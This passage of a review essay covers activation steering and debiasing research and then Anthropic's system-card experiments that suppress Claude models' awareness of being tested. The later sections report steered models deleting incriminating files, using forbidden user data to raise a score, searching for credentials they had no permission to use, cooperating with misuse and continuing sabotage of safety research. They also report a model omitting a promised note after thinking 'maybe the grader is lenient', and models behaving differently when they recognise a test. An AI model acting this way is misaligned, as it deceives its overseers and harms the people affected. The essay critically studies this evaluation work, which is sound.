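Mean projection also disturbed the embedding much less than INLP did. Of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 random words, it changed 8, while INLP changed 43. For 22 first names, it changed 24 of 66 neighbours and INLP changed 56. Most of the new neighbours were still first names after mean projection, but most were not after INLP. INLP therefore seems to move *Robert* next to *Pattinson* largely because it removes more directions than necessary.

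INLP did better on two other measures. One was WEAT, which tests for associations such as the one between male names and careers, and where a score of zero means no association. The scores on the three tests were 0.173, 0.191 and 0.110 after mean projection, and 0.008, 0.084 and −0.310 after INLP. INLP came closer to zero on the first two but overshot on the third, reversing the association. The other measure was word similarity. Mean projection raised the SimLex-999 score only from 0.373 to 0.385, while INLP raised it to 0.489.

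These gains could mean that the later rounds removed traces of gender that mean projection had missed. To test this, Haghighatkhah and colleagues replaced the later rounds with projections along random directions, choosing high-variance directions more often. This is close to the control that could explain why INLP improves word similarity. Over 500 runs, one mean projection followed by 34 random ones gave an average SimLex-999 score of 0.478. Thirty-five random projections alone, which used no information about gender, gave 0.447 and so produced about 64% of INLP's improvement.

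The researchers conclude that the improvement comes from reducing the number of dimensions. That seems mostly right, but random projections alone did not quite match INLP (their 95% interval was 0.43 to 0.46), so removing gender first may help a little. Removing gender first clearly mattered for WEAT, where random projections after mean projection brought the scores about as close to zero as INLP did, while random projections alone slightly raised most of them.

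The case for a single projection is weaker on the biographies task. Haghighatkhah and colleagues computed a separate mean projection for each of the 28 professions, so they removed many directions, though far fewer than INLP did. With BERT, this reduced the TPR gap by 52.2%, compared with 64.3% for INLP, at about the same accuracy. With averaged word vectors, mean projection did slightly better than INLP on both measures.

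### Debiasing other attributes and models

Most debiasing papers had tested only gender. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) compared five methods on gender, race and religion in the language models BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Two of the methods edit activations: INLP and SentenceDebias, which extends hard debiasing from words to sentences. Two others train the model further, either on text with words such as *he* and *she* swapped (counterfactual data augmentation) or with more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

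One of the three bias measures was SEAT, a version of WEAT that inserts the words into simple sentences. The table gives the average size of the association, so lower scores mean less measured bias.

| Model and attribute | No edit | Word swapping | INLP | SentenceDebias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gender | 0.620 | 0.722 | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| BERT, race | 0.620 | 0.569 | 0.639 | 0.612 |
| BERT, religion | 0.492 | 0.339 | 0.460 | 0.439 |
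| GPT-2, gender | 0.113 | 0.480 | 0.119 | 0.251 |
| GPT-2, race | 0.448 | 0.139 | 0.447 | 0.421 |
| GPT-2, religion | 0.376 | 0.138 | 0.375 | 0.547 |

INLP made a large difference only for gender in BERT. For race and religion, it changed almost nothing, while word swapping helped in all four cases. The result for gender in GPT-2 is weak evidence about any method, because SEAT detected no statistically significant bias in the unedited model.

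GPT-2 did show gender bias on StereoSet, another of the measures. Each StereoSet item has two completions of a sentence, one stereotypical and one anti-stereotypical. The score is the percentage of items on which the model prefers the stereotype, so a model with no overall preference scores 50%. INLP lowered the gender score from 60.28% to 57.25% in BERT and from 62.65% to 60.17% in GPT-2, but slightly raised the race score in both models.

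Meade and colleagues also found that lower scores on such tests often came with worse language modelling, though performance on ordinary language-understanding tasks changed little. The decline in language modelling makes the scores hard to interpret, because a model that chose completions at random would get a perfect 50%.

The fifth method, Self-Debias, was the most consistent. It prompts the model to write biased text, notes which words become likely, and makes those words less likely in the real output, all without editing activations. In BERT this lowered the StereoSet score by 0.94 points for gender, 2.73 for race and 2.44 for religion. Steering research later produced a similar result when AxBench ranked prompting above activation edits.

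### How an average can hide reversals

Early steering papers mostly reported average effects over a set of prompts. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effects on individual prompts. They applied contrastive activation addition to Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, using 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about personality, opinions and behaviours relevant to AI safety.

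For each question, they took the model's score for the answer that matches the behaviour and subtracted its score for the other answer. They measured this difference at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line. The slope, which they call steerability, is positive if adding the vector moves the model toward the behaviour and negative if it moves the model away.

Every behaviour had some questions with negative slopes, meaning that steering moved them the wrong way, and on several datasets this happened for almost half the questions. Questions about myopic reward formed two separate clusters, one much easier to steer than the other. Myopic reward was one of the behaviours for which contrastive activation addition had originally looked successful on average.

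A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the behaviour corresponds to answer A in half the questions and to answer B in the other half. The vector has two effects on the score difference: it adds 0.5 in favour of the behaviour, and it adds 1 in favour of B, whatever B says. The slopes are then

- 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 when the behaviour is answer B
- 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 when the behaviour is answer A

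The vector moves half the questions the wrong way, though it seems to work because the average slope is 0.5. The usual controls wouldn't reveal this, since a random vector would probably have an average slope near zero, and subtracting the steering vector would reverse the average effect, as expected. One has to look at the two groups of questions separately to see the problem.

Tan and colleagues found that steering often depended on the answer's letter, or on whether it was "Yes" or "No". The preferred letter differed between datasets. They had balanced the letters when they computed the vectors, so balancing the data is evidently not enough to prevent these biases. The biases explained much of the variation in steering between questions in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

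The vectors generalised better across prompts than across questions. The researchers computed each vector with a neutral prompt, then tested it with system or user prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets that were easy to steer with the neutral prompt usually stayed easy to steer with the others, with rank correlations of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. Vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts under which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This is a drawback because steering is often meant to produce behaviour that the model wouldn't otherwise show.

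Steerability also correlated at 0.769 between the two models, so Tan and colleagues conclude that it is mostly a property of the dataset, though two models are a small sample. All of their tests used multiple-choice questions, so the exact share of reversals may not apply to free-form text.

### Predicting which vectors will work

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether steering success can be predicted from the dataset beforehand. Across 36 datasets of the same kind, again with contrastive activation addition and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, two properties of the training data predicted how reliably a vector would work.

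One was how well the training examples agree on a direction. Scale the activation difference dᵢ of each pair to length 1 and call the average m. The average cosine between the differences and m is then

average of (dᵢ·m)/|m| = (m·m)/|m| = |m|

The length of the average measures how closely the differences agree in direction. If they all point the same way, the length is 1. If the length is 0.2, a typical difference is at an angle of about 78° to the steering vector, and the vector is a poor summary of most of the examples it came from.

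The other predictor was how well the vector separates the two classes. Braun projected the activations onto the line between the class means and compared the gap between the means with the spread around them. If both classes are normally distributed, about 16% of each class falls on the wrong side of the midpoint when the gap is two standard deviations, and about 40% when it is half a standard deviation.

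Both checks take little extra work because they need only the activations already collected to compute the vector. The first has a precedent in debiasing, where Bolukbasi and colleagues checked that their ten word pairs shared one dominant direction.

Braun attributes unreliable steering to behaviours that a single linear direction can't represent well. That is plausible, but the correlations also fit other explanations. Activation differences could point in different directions because the labels are poor or because the dataset mixes several behaviours under one name. Tan and colleagues had suggested all three explanations for behaviours they could not steer.

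Changing the prompts used to compute the vector did not make steering reliable. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a workshop paper on the same experiments, reports that vectors from all seven types of prompt had the intended effect on average, but often had the opposite effect on individual examples. The seven vectors for a behaviour worked about equally well, even though they often pointed in different directions.

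### Larger models and other families

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, tested contrastive activation addition on the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. They measured one behaviour, choosing to decline a harmful request in a multiple-choice question, and tried every layer. The largest effect at any layer shrank as the models grew. For x billion parameters, they fitted the curve

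y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

which gives about 0.21, 0.09 and 0.08 for the three models.

This is too little evidence for a scaling law. The curve has three adjustable parameters and the study has only three models, so a close fit is almost no evidence that the curve's shape is right. Ali and colleagues report varying the layer but not the strength, so the larger models might just need a longer vector. They acknowledge that other behaviours might give different results.

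In *Steering off Course*, the widest replication, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They studied two methods related to contrastive activation addition, but not that method itself. Both try to replace the worked examples in a prompt with a vector. Given several countries and their capitals, for example, a language model will usually continue the pattern. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on such prompts. It is added to the residual stream when the prompt contains a new country without examples. A task vector is an activation from a prompt with examples, and it replaces the model's activation on the new prompt.

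Da Silva and colleagues used 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses and translation. They compared the accuracy the model reached with each vector to its accuracy with five examples in the prompt. The table shows the share of model–task combinations in which the vector recovered at least a given fraction of the five-example accuracy.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
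|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Even these figures are too favorable, because the researchers always used the best layer and, for the second row, also the best strength and number of heads for each model and task. They tested function vectors on only 50 words per task, so some of the chosen settings will have scored highest by chance.

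A function vector is supposed to work because a few attention heads carry most of the information about the task, but this was true only for some tasks. In one version of Mistral, the vector for capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, about a tenth of the total. The researchers tested task vectors on seven models with at least 13 billion parameters, and they worked fairly well on all seven, so larger models were not uniformly harder to steer. The researchers also compared the models' architectures and, for one model, its stages of training, but found no clear pattern that explained the differences between families.

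Da Silva and colleagues also replicated DoLa, which adds no vector but tries to make answers more factual by comparing the predictions of a model's last layer with those of an earlier one. The original evaluation treated unnormalised scores as log-probabilities, which can favour answers of a certain length. With that scoring, DoLa raised the share of probability that the first LLaMA 7B gave to true answers on TruthfulQA from 0.41 to 0.64. With correct scoring, it reached only 0.52. Llama 2 7B improved only from 0.43 to 0.44, and Qwen 2 72B fell from 0.63 to 0.46.

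### What the surveys report

Two large surveys appeared in 2025. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* covers more than 130 papers, over 100 of them from the preceding year. It concludes that the field needs benchmarks for comparing methods thoroughly. According to its introduction, practical use requires progress on reliability, robustness to new kinds of input, long-form text, steering several concepts at once, and preserving the model's general abilities. Replications had already found problems with reliability and robustness.

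According to the same survey, representation engineering tends to control behaviour better than prompting or finetuning and to do little damage to a model's abilities. This conflicts with the results of AxBench and later tests, probably because a survey can only add up the comparisons that researchers chose to make. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, an online review, notes that researchers mostly evaluate a steering method on datasets made for that method, and often leave out earlier datasets and common benchmarks. If most of the surveyed papers compared steering with a weak prompt, the survey's totals will favour steering too.

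Several benchmarks existed by October 2026, but Yang and colleagues still describe the evaluations as fragmented. FaithSteer-BENCH tests reliability under changing conditions, but at only one steering strength. SteerEval covers different kinds of behaviour and levels of detail, and CLaS-Bench covers 32 languages. A method might do well on one of these without being tested on the others.

The surveys connect steering to debiasing mainly through theory. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, base the whole field on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode concepts as directions. They cite word2vec analogies as early evidence and warn that activation steering, bias removal and linear probes may all be unreliable if the hypothesis is false. They consider the hypothesis well supported for some features but not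 all. The *Taxonomy* survey cites the affine steering of Singh and colleagues, which grew out of concept erasure research, as an example of a new function for steering.

### Robust effects and what they represent

Replication can establish that an effect holds for new inputs, prompts and models, but not, by itself, that a vector represents the concept it is named after. The surveys sometimes draw that second conclusion too quickly. According to the *Taxonomy* survey, seeing the expected change in output can verify that researchers have found the representation behind it, and Bartoszcze and colleagues make a similar claim about experiments that manipulate activations. But a vector that favours the letter B can repeatedly produce the expected change if B is usually the right answer. Braun's seven vectors raise a different difficulty. If several directions work equally well, researchers can't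 infer from their success which of them, if any, is the model's own representation of the behaviour.

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) shows how large the gap between the two claims can be. It compares vectors from contrastive activation addition with five random vectors of the same length, under different encodings of the answers. With the original encoding, the advantage over the random vectors averaged 4.94 standardised units, ranging from 4.84 to 5.06 depending on the random vector. With the encoding reversed, the advantage was zero. Two other encodings gave 5.49 and 4.71, so the vectors did more than favour a letter, but part of their effect evidently depended on how the answers were labelled. Repeating the original experiment with more random vectors would not have revealed this dependence.

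A steering vector can also combine several concepts, even when it is a reproducible difference in means. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks vectors down into a few reusable parts, on the differences between pairs of activations. Steering with each part separately had distinguishable effects.

Better controls help but have their own problems. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) examined 960 interventions on the model Qwen3-14B. Ordinary random vectors were nearly perpendicular to the steering vector, a familiar weakness. Shuffling the labels within each pair is equivalent to randomly flipping the signs of the differences used to build the steering vector, and the vectors this produced were often too similar to the real one. About a quarter had a cosine above 0.5 with it, and their effects closely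 followed this similarity (a correlation of 0.94).

The reason is easy to see in an example. Take 100 pairs, and suppose that each difference consists of a shared part of length 1 and a perpendicular part of length 1 that is unique to the pair. Flipping signs at random might leave 55 positive and 45 negative. The shared parts then average to 0.1. The unique parts point in unrelated directions, so their average also has a length of about 0.1. The cosine between this control and the shared direction is

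0.1 / √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.71

Both parts are small, but rescaling the control to the length of the steering vector makes them large again. Using more pairs doesn't help, because both parts shrink at the same rate. The control is most contaminated when the differences agree well, which is also when Braun's results suggest steering works best.

A shuffled vector that works as well as the steering vector is not necessarily evidence against the steering vector, because the two may be similar. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, every sign-flipped vector that exceeded the steering vector's average effect had a cosine similarity above 0.80 with it, so these controls were nearly copies. If papers reported each control's cosine similarity with the steering vector, readers could tell whether the control or the steering vector had failed.

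## Developers' reports of steering their own models

Developers of commercial models have also steered them, at first as a demonstration and later in safety testing. In May 2024 Anthropic briefly let the public talk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its Claude model that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in nearly every conversation because researchers had amplified a single internal feature. Anthropic has since used steering to find out whether a model behaves well in a safety test partly because it recognises the test.

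### Suppressing awareness of a test

Before releasing a model, Anthropic places it in invented situations that give it a chance to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. It publishes the results in a system card released with the model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), models that identify a situation as a test rarely take the harmful action. In one set of 100 scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it might be in a test more than 80% of the time, and it never took the harmful action. Discarding the responses that mention a test may not solve this problem, because a model might represent a situation as a test without writing so.

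The researchers therefore tried to suppress this representation. If the model then behaves worse, its good behaviour in the test may have depended on recognising the test, and it may also behave worse in real use. This resembles amnesic probing, which removes a property to see whether the model relied on it. But Anthropic's edit subtracts a fixed vector at every token, which shifts activations away from "this is a test" without erasing anything.

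### Fourteen vectors in Sonnet 4.5

The researchers chose 14 vectors that might represent the model's awareness of being tested. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder trained on activations from a middle layer. Each feature has a direction, and its label comes from the kinds of text that activate it. Four of the ten had become more active on safety tests in the later stages of training: "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". The researchers found the other six less systematically, for example by looking at which features were active when the model mentioned a test.

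The remaining four vectors each came from a single pair of prompts, as in activation addition. One was the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario." minus the activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario." Another, Testing vs. Conversation, contrasted an assistant being tested with one talking to a user. The researchers tuned the strength by hand to get a large effect without garbling the text, and excluded responses that a classifier judged garbled.

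In the 100 scenarios, subtracting any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests significantly less often. The most effective vectors raised the rate of harmful actions from 0% to 8% or 9%, and most of the others gave rates between 0% and 5%. As a control, the researchers used ten random features from the same autoencoder, scaled to the same length as the chosen features. The random features had a smaller effect on mentions of tests and produced no harmful actions.

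Random features are a stricter control than random numbers. If all ten ran on all 100 scenarios, they also provide 1,000 trials without a harmful action. Eight or nine harmful actions in 100 trials with the chosen vector clearly stand out from that. A single one does not, because if it were equally likely to occur in any of the 1,100 trials, it would fall among those 100 one time in 11.

The control suits the ten features better than the four prompt-pair vectors, whose lengths varied. When Anthropic subtracted one of those four, Testing vs. Conversation, the model completed some routine tasks and then deleted files that incriminated it, without writing any reasoning about whether it should. The unsteered model had refused to delete them and had not mentioned a test. Anthropic takes this as suggestive evidence that unspoken awareness of being tested contributed to the refusal, but acknowledges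 that subtracting the vector may simply have impaired the model's reasoning.

The effect also varied between sets of scenarios. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the unsteered model mentioned a test every time, and suppression led to harmful actions in at most a few. In scenarios about financial crime, the unsteered model mentioned a test only 10% of the time, and suppression led to no harmful actions.

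Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, took the harmful action in about 11% of the original 100 scenarios without steering, a higher rate than Sonnet 4.5 showed with any steering vector. Anthropic concludes that awareness of tests explains only part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement. This is reasonable, but the comparison is slightly uneven because Sonnet 4's own awareness of the test was not suppressed.

The researchers also suppressed awareness in longer conversations where another model set up the situation and flagged concerning behaviour. At least two vectors increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects were well outside the range for random features. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading situations and did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

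### Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

Anthropic repeated the experiment on later models with different vectors and controls:

| Model | Vectors suppressed | Layers and strength | Control | Effect on misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 10 features, 4 prompt pairs | Tuned by hand | 10 random features | From 0% to at most 8–9% in 100 scenarios |
| Opus 4.6 | 4 from prompt pairs | All layers, 0.1 | Unrelated prompt pairs | Moderate increase in conversations with one vector |
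| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 from prompt pairs | All layers, 0.1 | Unrelated prompt pairs | Moderate increase in conversations with all three |

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic scaled the vectors so that a strength of 1 matched the average length of an activation in the middle layer. The researchers subtracted them at a strength of 0.1, roughly the highest they could use without making odd output noticeably more common. Edits at different layers add up in the residual stream, so subtracting the same vector at ten layers, each time with a tenth of an activation's length, would subtract a full activation's length in total.

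The controls came from applying the same procedure to pairs of sentences unrelated to tests, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station".

Only the Testing vs. Conversation vector had more than a small effect on Opus 4.6. Subtracting it made the model mention tests less and behave somewhat worse. Its rate of misaligned behaviour rose above that of unsteered Opus 4.5 but stayed below that of unsteered Sonnet 4.5. Most of the increase came from the model cooperating with people who wanted to misuse it and following harmful system prompts. In separate tests that included blackmail and research sabotage, harmful actions stayed near zero with every vector, even when the model mentioned the test substantially less.

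Anthropic steered Claude Mythos Preview with new vectors for recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. An automated pipeline generated the pairs of prompts. All three vectors reduced mentions of tests and moderately increased misaligned behaviour, though it remained less frequent than in unsteered Opus 4.6. Cooperation with misuse again increased the most. Deception changed little, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it.

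The written account of this experiment is not entirely consistent. Anthropic reports that all three vectors had an effect, then adds that "the other evaluation awareness vectors" had more modest or nonsignificant effects, without saying which vector they are being compared with. The same sentence appears in the Opus 4.6 card, where that vector was Testing vs. Conversation. Most of the results are in charts, so readers have few exact numbers to resolve the discrepancy.

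Anthropic later used the same three vectors on Claude Opus 4.7. The effect on deception and important omissions was slightly larger than in previous models but still modest.

### Did the edit damage the model?

Subtracting a vector might make a model behave worse by damaging it. The random controls are the best evidence against this. They produced no harmful actions in Sonnet 4.5's 100 scenarios, and they had much smaller effects than Testing vs. Conversation in Opus 4.6's conversations.

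Anthropic also tested Opus 4.6 on two sets of questions from LAB-Bench, a benchmark of practical biology, to find out whether the model hid its knowledge when it recognised a test. Accuracy did not change significantly when the researchers subtracted the vectors. This also makes it unlikely that the subtraction broadly damaged the model, although a model could still answer questions about laboratory methods correctly while becoming worse at noticing harmful requests.

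One conversation suggests that Sonnet 4.5 could still recognize a policy violation when steered. The researchers subtracted the "fake or suspicious content" feature in a scenario where the model had to build a content filter and had access to user data marked "do not use". The unsteered model refused to use the data, but the steered model used it to improve its score while writing that this violated the policy. A single conversation can't establish how often this happens.

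### Did the edit change something else?

Random controls cannot rule out that a vector represents a second concept along with awareness of the test. Anthropic thinks it unlikely that its vectors mix awareness with ethical behaviour, because the prompt pairs do not mention good or bad conduct and the features do not appear to represent such conduct.

Suspicion seems a more plausible second concept than ethics. The "fake or suspicious content" feature makes the model more likely to write words such as *fraud* and *suspicious*. Subtracting it could make the model less suspicious of the people it talks to, as well as less likely to classify a scenario as fake. A less suspicious model would probably cooperate more with misuse even if awareness of tests did not affect its behavior.

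Anthropic raises a similar possibility for Opus 4.6. The model may recognise attempts at misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, and it may do this in real use too. If so, suppressing this awareness would remove a safeguard that works outside tests, and the experiment would make the unedited model look less safe than it is. The blogger thezvi suggests in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this should not be very hard to test. One way would be to check how often the unedited model considers whether it is being tested when it declines real attempts at misuse. If it does so about as often as in the evaluations, the safeguard is probably available in both settings.

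Anthropic trained a version of Mythos Preview to translate individual activations into short descriptions, then checked these for signs of evaluation awareness, meaning that the model represents its situation as a test. In test conversations, 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness, spoken or unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Of about 2,700 turns from the company's own coding sessions, seven showed any awareness. This supports the assumption that awareness is rarer in real use, but coding sessions are usually less dramatic than the tests, and the translations can contain invented details.

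The same investigation gives a reason to doubt the steering vectors. The researchers built a probe in much the same way as those vectors, from the difference in means between prompts that described a test and prompts that did not. The probe's scores were noisy and correlated only weakly with the judgements based on translated activations, so at least one of these methods must be a poor measure of awareness.

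Steering may also fail to suppress all of a model's awareness that it is being tested. In the blackmail test on Opus 4.6, subtracting Testing vs. Conversation nearly eliminated written mentions of a test. Anthropic then applied a similar translation method to 50 randomly chosen tokens in each response and found that unspoken awareness had fallen substantially but was still fairly common. The near-zero rate of blackmail after steering is therefore only weak evidence of what the model would do if it believed the situation was real.

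For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic also studied how the features relate to behaviour without steering. The researchers collected 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model and excluded those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, the activity of the four features that had grown during training predicted which responses contained harmful actions only slightly better than chance. This suggests that awareness has some influence at its natural level, but that most of the variation in the model's behaviour has other causes.

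### Steering toward calm, caution and risk

Anthropic also used steering to study why early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. The researchers cut off real coding sessions just before such an action, then had the model continue from there while they added or subtracted various vectors.

Vectors for calm emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed", reduced deliberation and made destructive actions more common. Vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect, as did persona vectors for traits such as caution and perfectionism. The emotion vectors came from stories about characters who felt the emotion, and the persona vectors came from models prompted to act out a personality.

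The account of this experiment mentions no random vectors, but it does compare adding each vector with subtracting it. It also includes a useful check on unsteered sessions, where the natural pattern matched the effects of steering. In those sessions, activations extended further along the calm directions and less far along the cautious ones before destructive actions than before harmless pauses to think.

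In a session where the model was searching for login credentials it had no permission to use, both adding and subtracting an "unsafe and risky code" feature made it search less. After subtraction, the model continued its task by ordinary means, while after addition it often described the task as unsafe and refused to go on. The two edits therefore worked in different ways, although a reduction in both directions would usually suggest that steering had merely disrupted the model.

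Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative judgement of it. In some other sessions, moderate steering with such a feature made the bad action more common, while stronger steering led to refusals. This is a problem for the experiments on evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which used a single strength, because a vector with little effect at 0.1 might have a larger or opposite effect at another strength.

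### Reading activations and improving the tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) analyzes Claude Opus 5's activations by reading them, not editing them. A network turns the activations into short descriptions, and another Claude model looks for differences between these and what Opus 5 wrote. While auditing expenses in one task, Opus 5 noticed that two rules would count the same receipt twice and wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap. The descriptions at that point included "maybe the grader is lenient", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final answer contained the double-counted total without the note. Since the researchers do not report editing the activations behind this description, the example can't show whether they caused the omission.

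The UK government's AI Security Institute, which also tested Opus 5 before its release, tried to make its scenarios more realistic. Opus 5 mentioned a possible test in 9.8% of the institute's main evaluation. In another evaluation, the model picked up work in which it had apparently already begun to sabotage safety research, and it actively continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 samples. But when the institute showed the model pairs of real transcripts and synthetic copies, it correctly identified which was which 95% of the time. The institute therefore cautions that good results in its tests may not represent the model's behaviour in real use.

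More realistic tests avoid the unknown side effects of an edit, but they work only as long as the model can't tell them from real use. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, although this awareness had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. Anthropic also reported significant rates of test awareness in Mythos 5, which the model did not always put into words.

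Outsiders cannot easily check the steering experiments because Anthropic does not release its models' weights. The company chose the vectors, steering strengths and tests, and it has an interest in the results. The vectors and controls changed between Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so the later experiments are not exact repetitions. Still, cooperation with harmful requests was the main effect in all three, which makes a chance result less likely.

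Claude models also did much of the scoring. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that when the evaluators come largely from the same model family, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Human raters who don't know which responses came from a steered model could check a sample of the scores. An outside institute could also choose vectors and controls for Anthropic to run, so the company would not have to release its weights.
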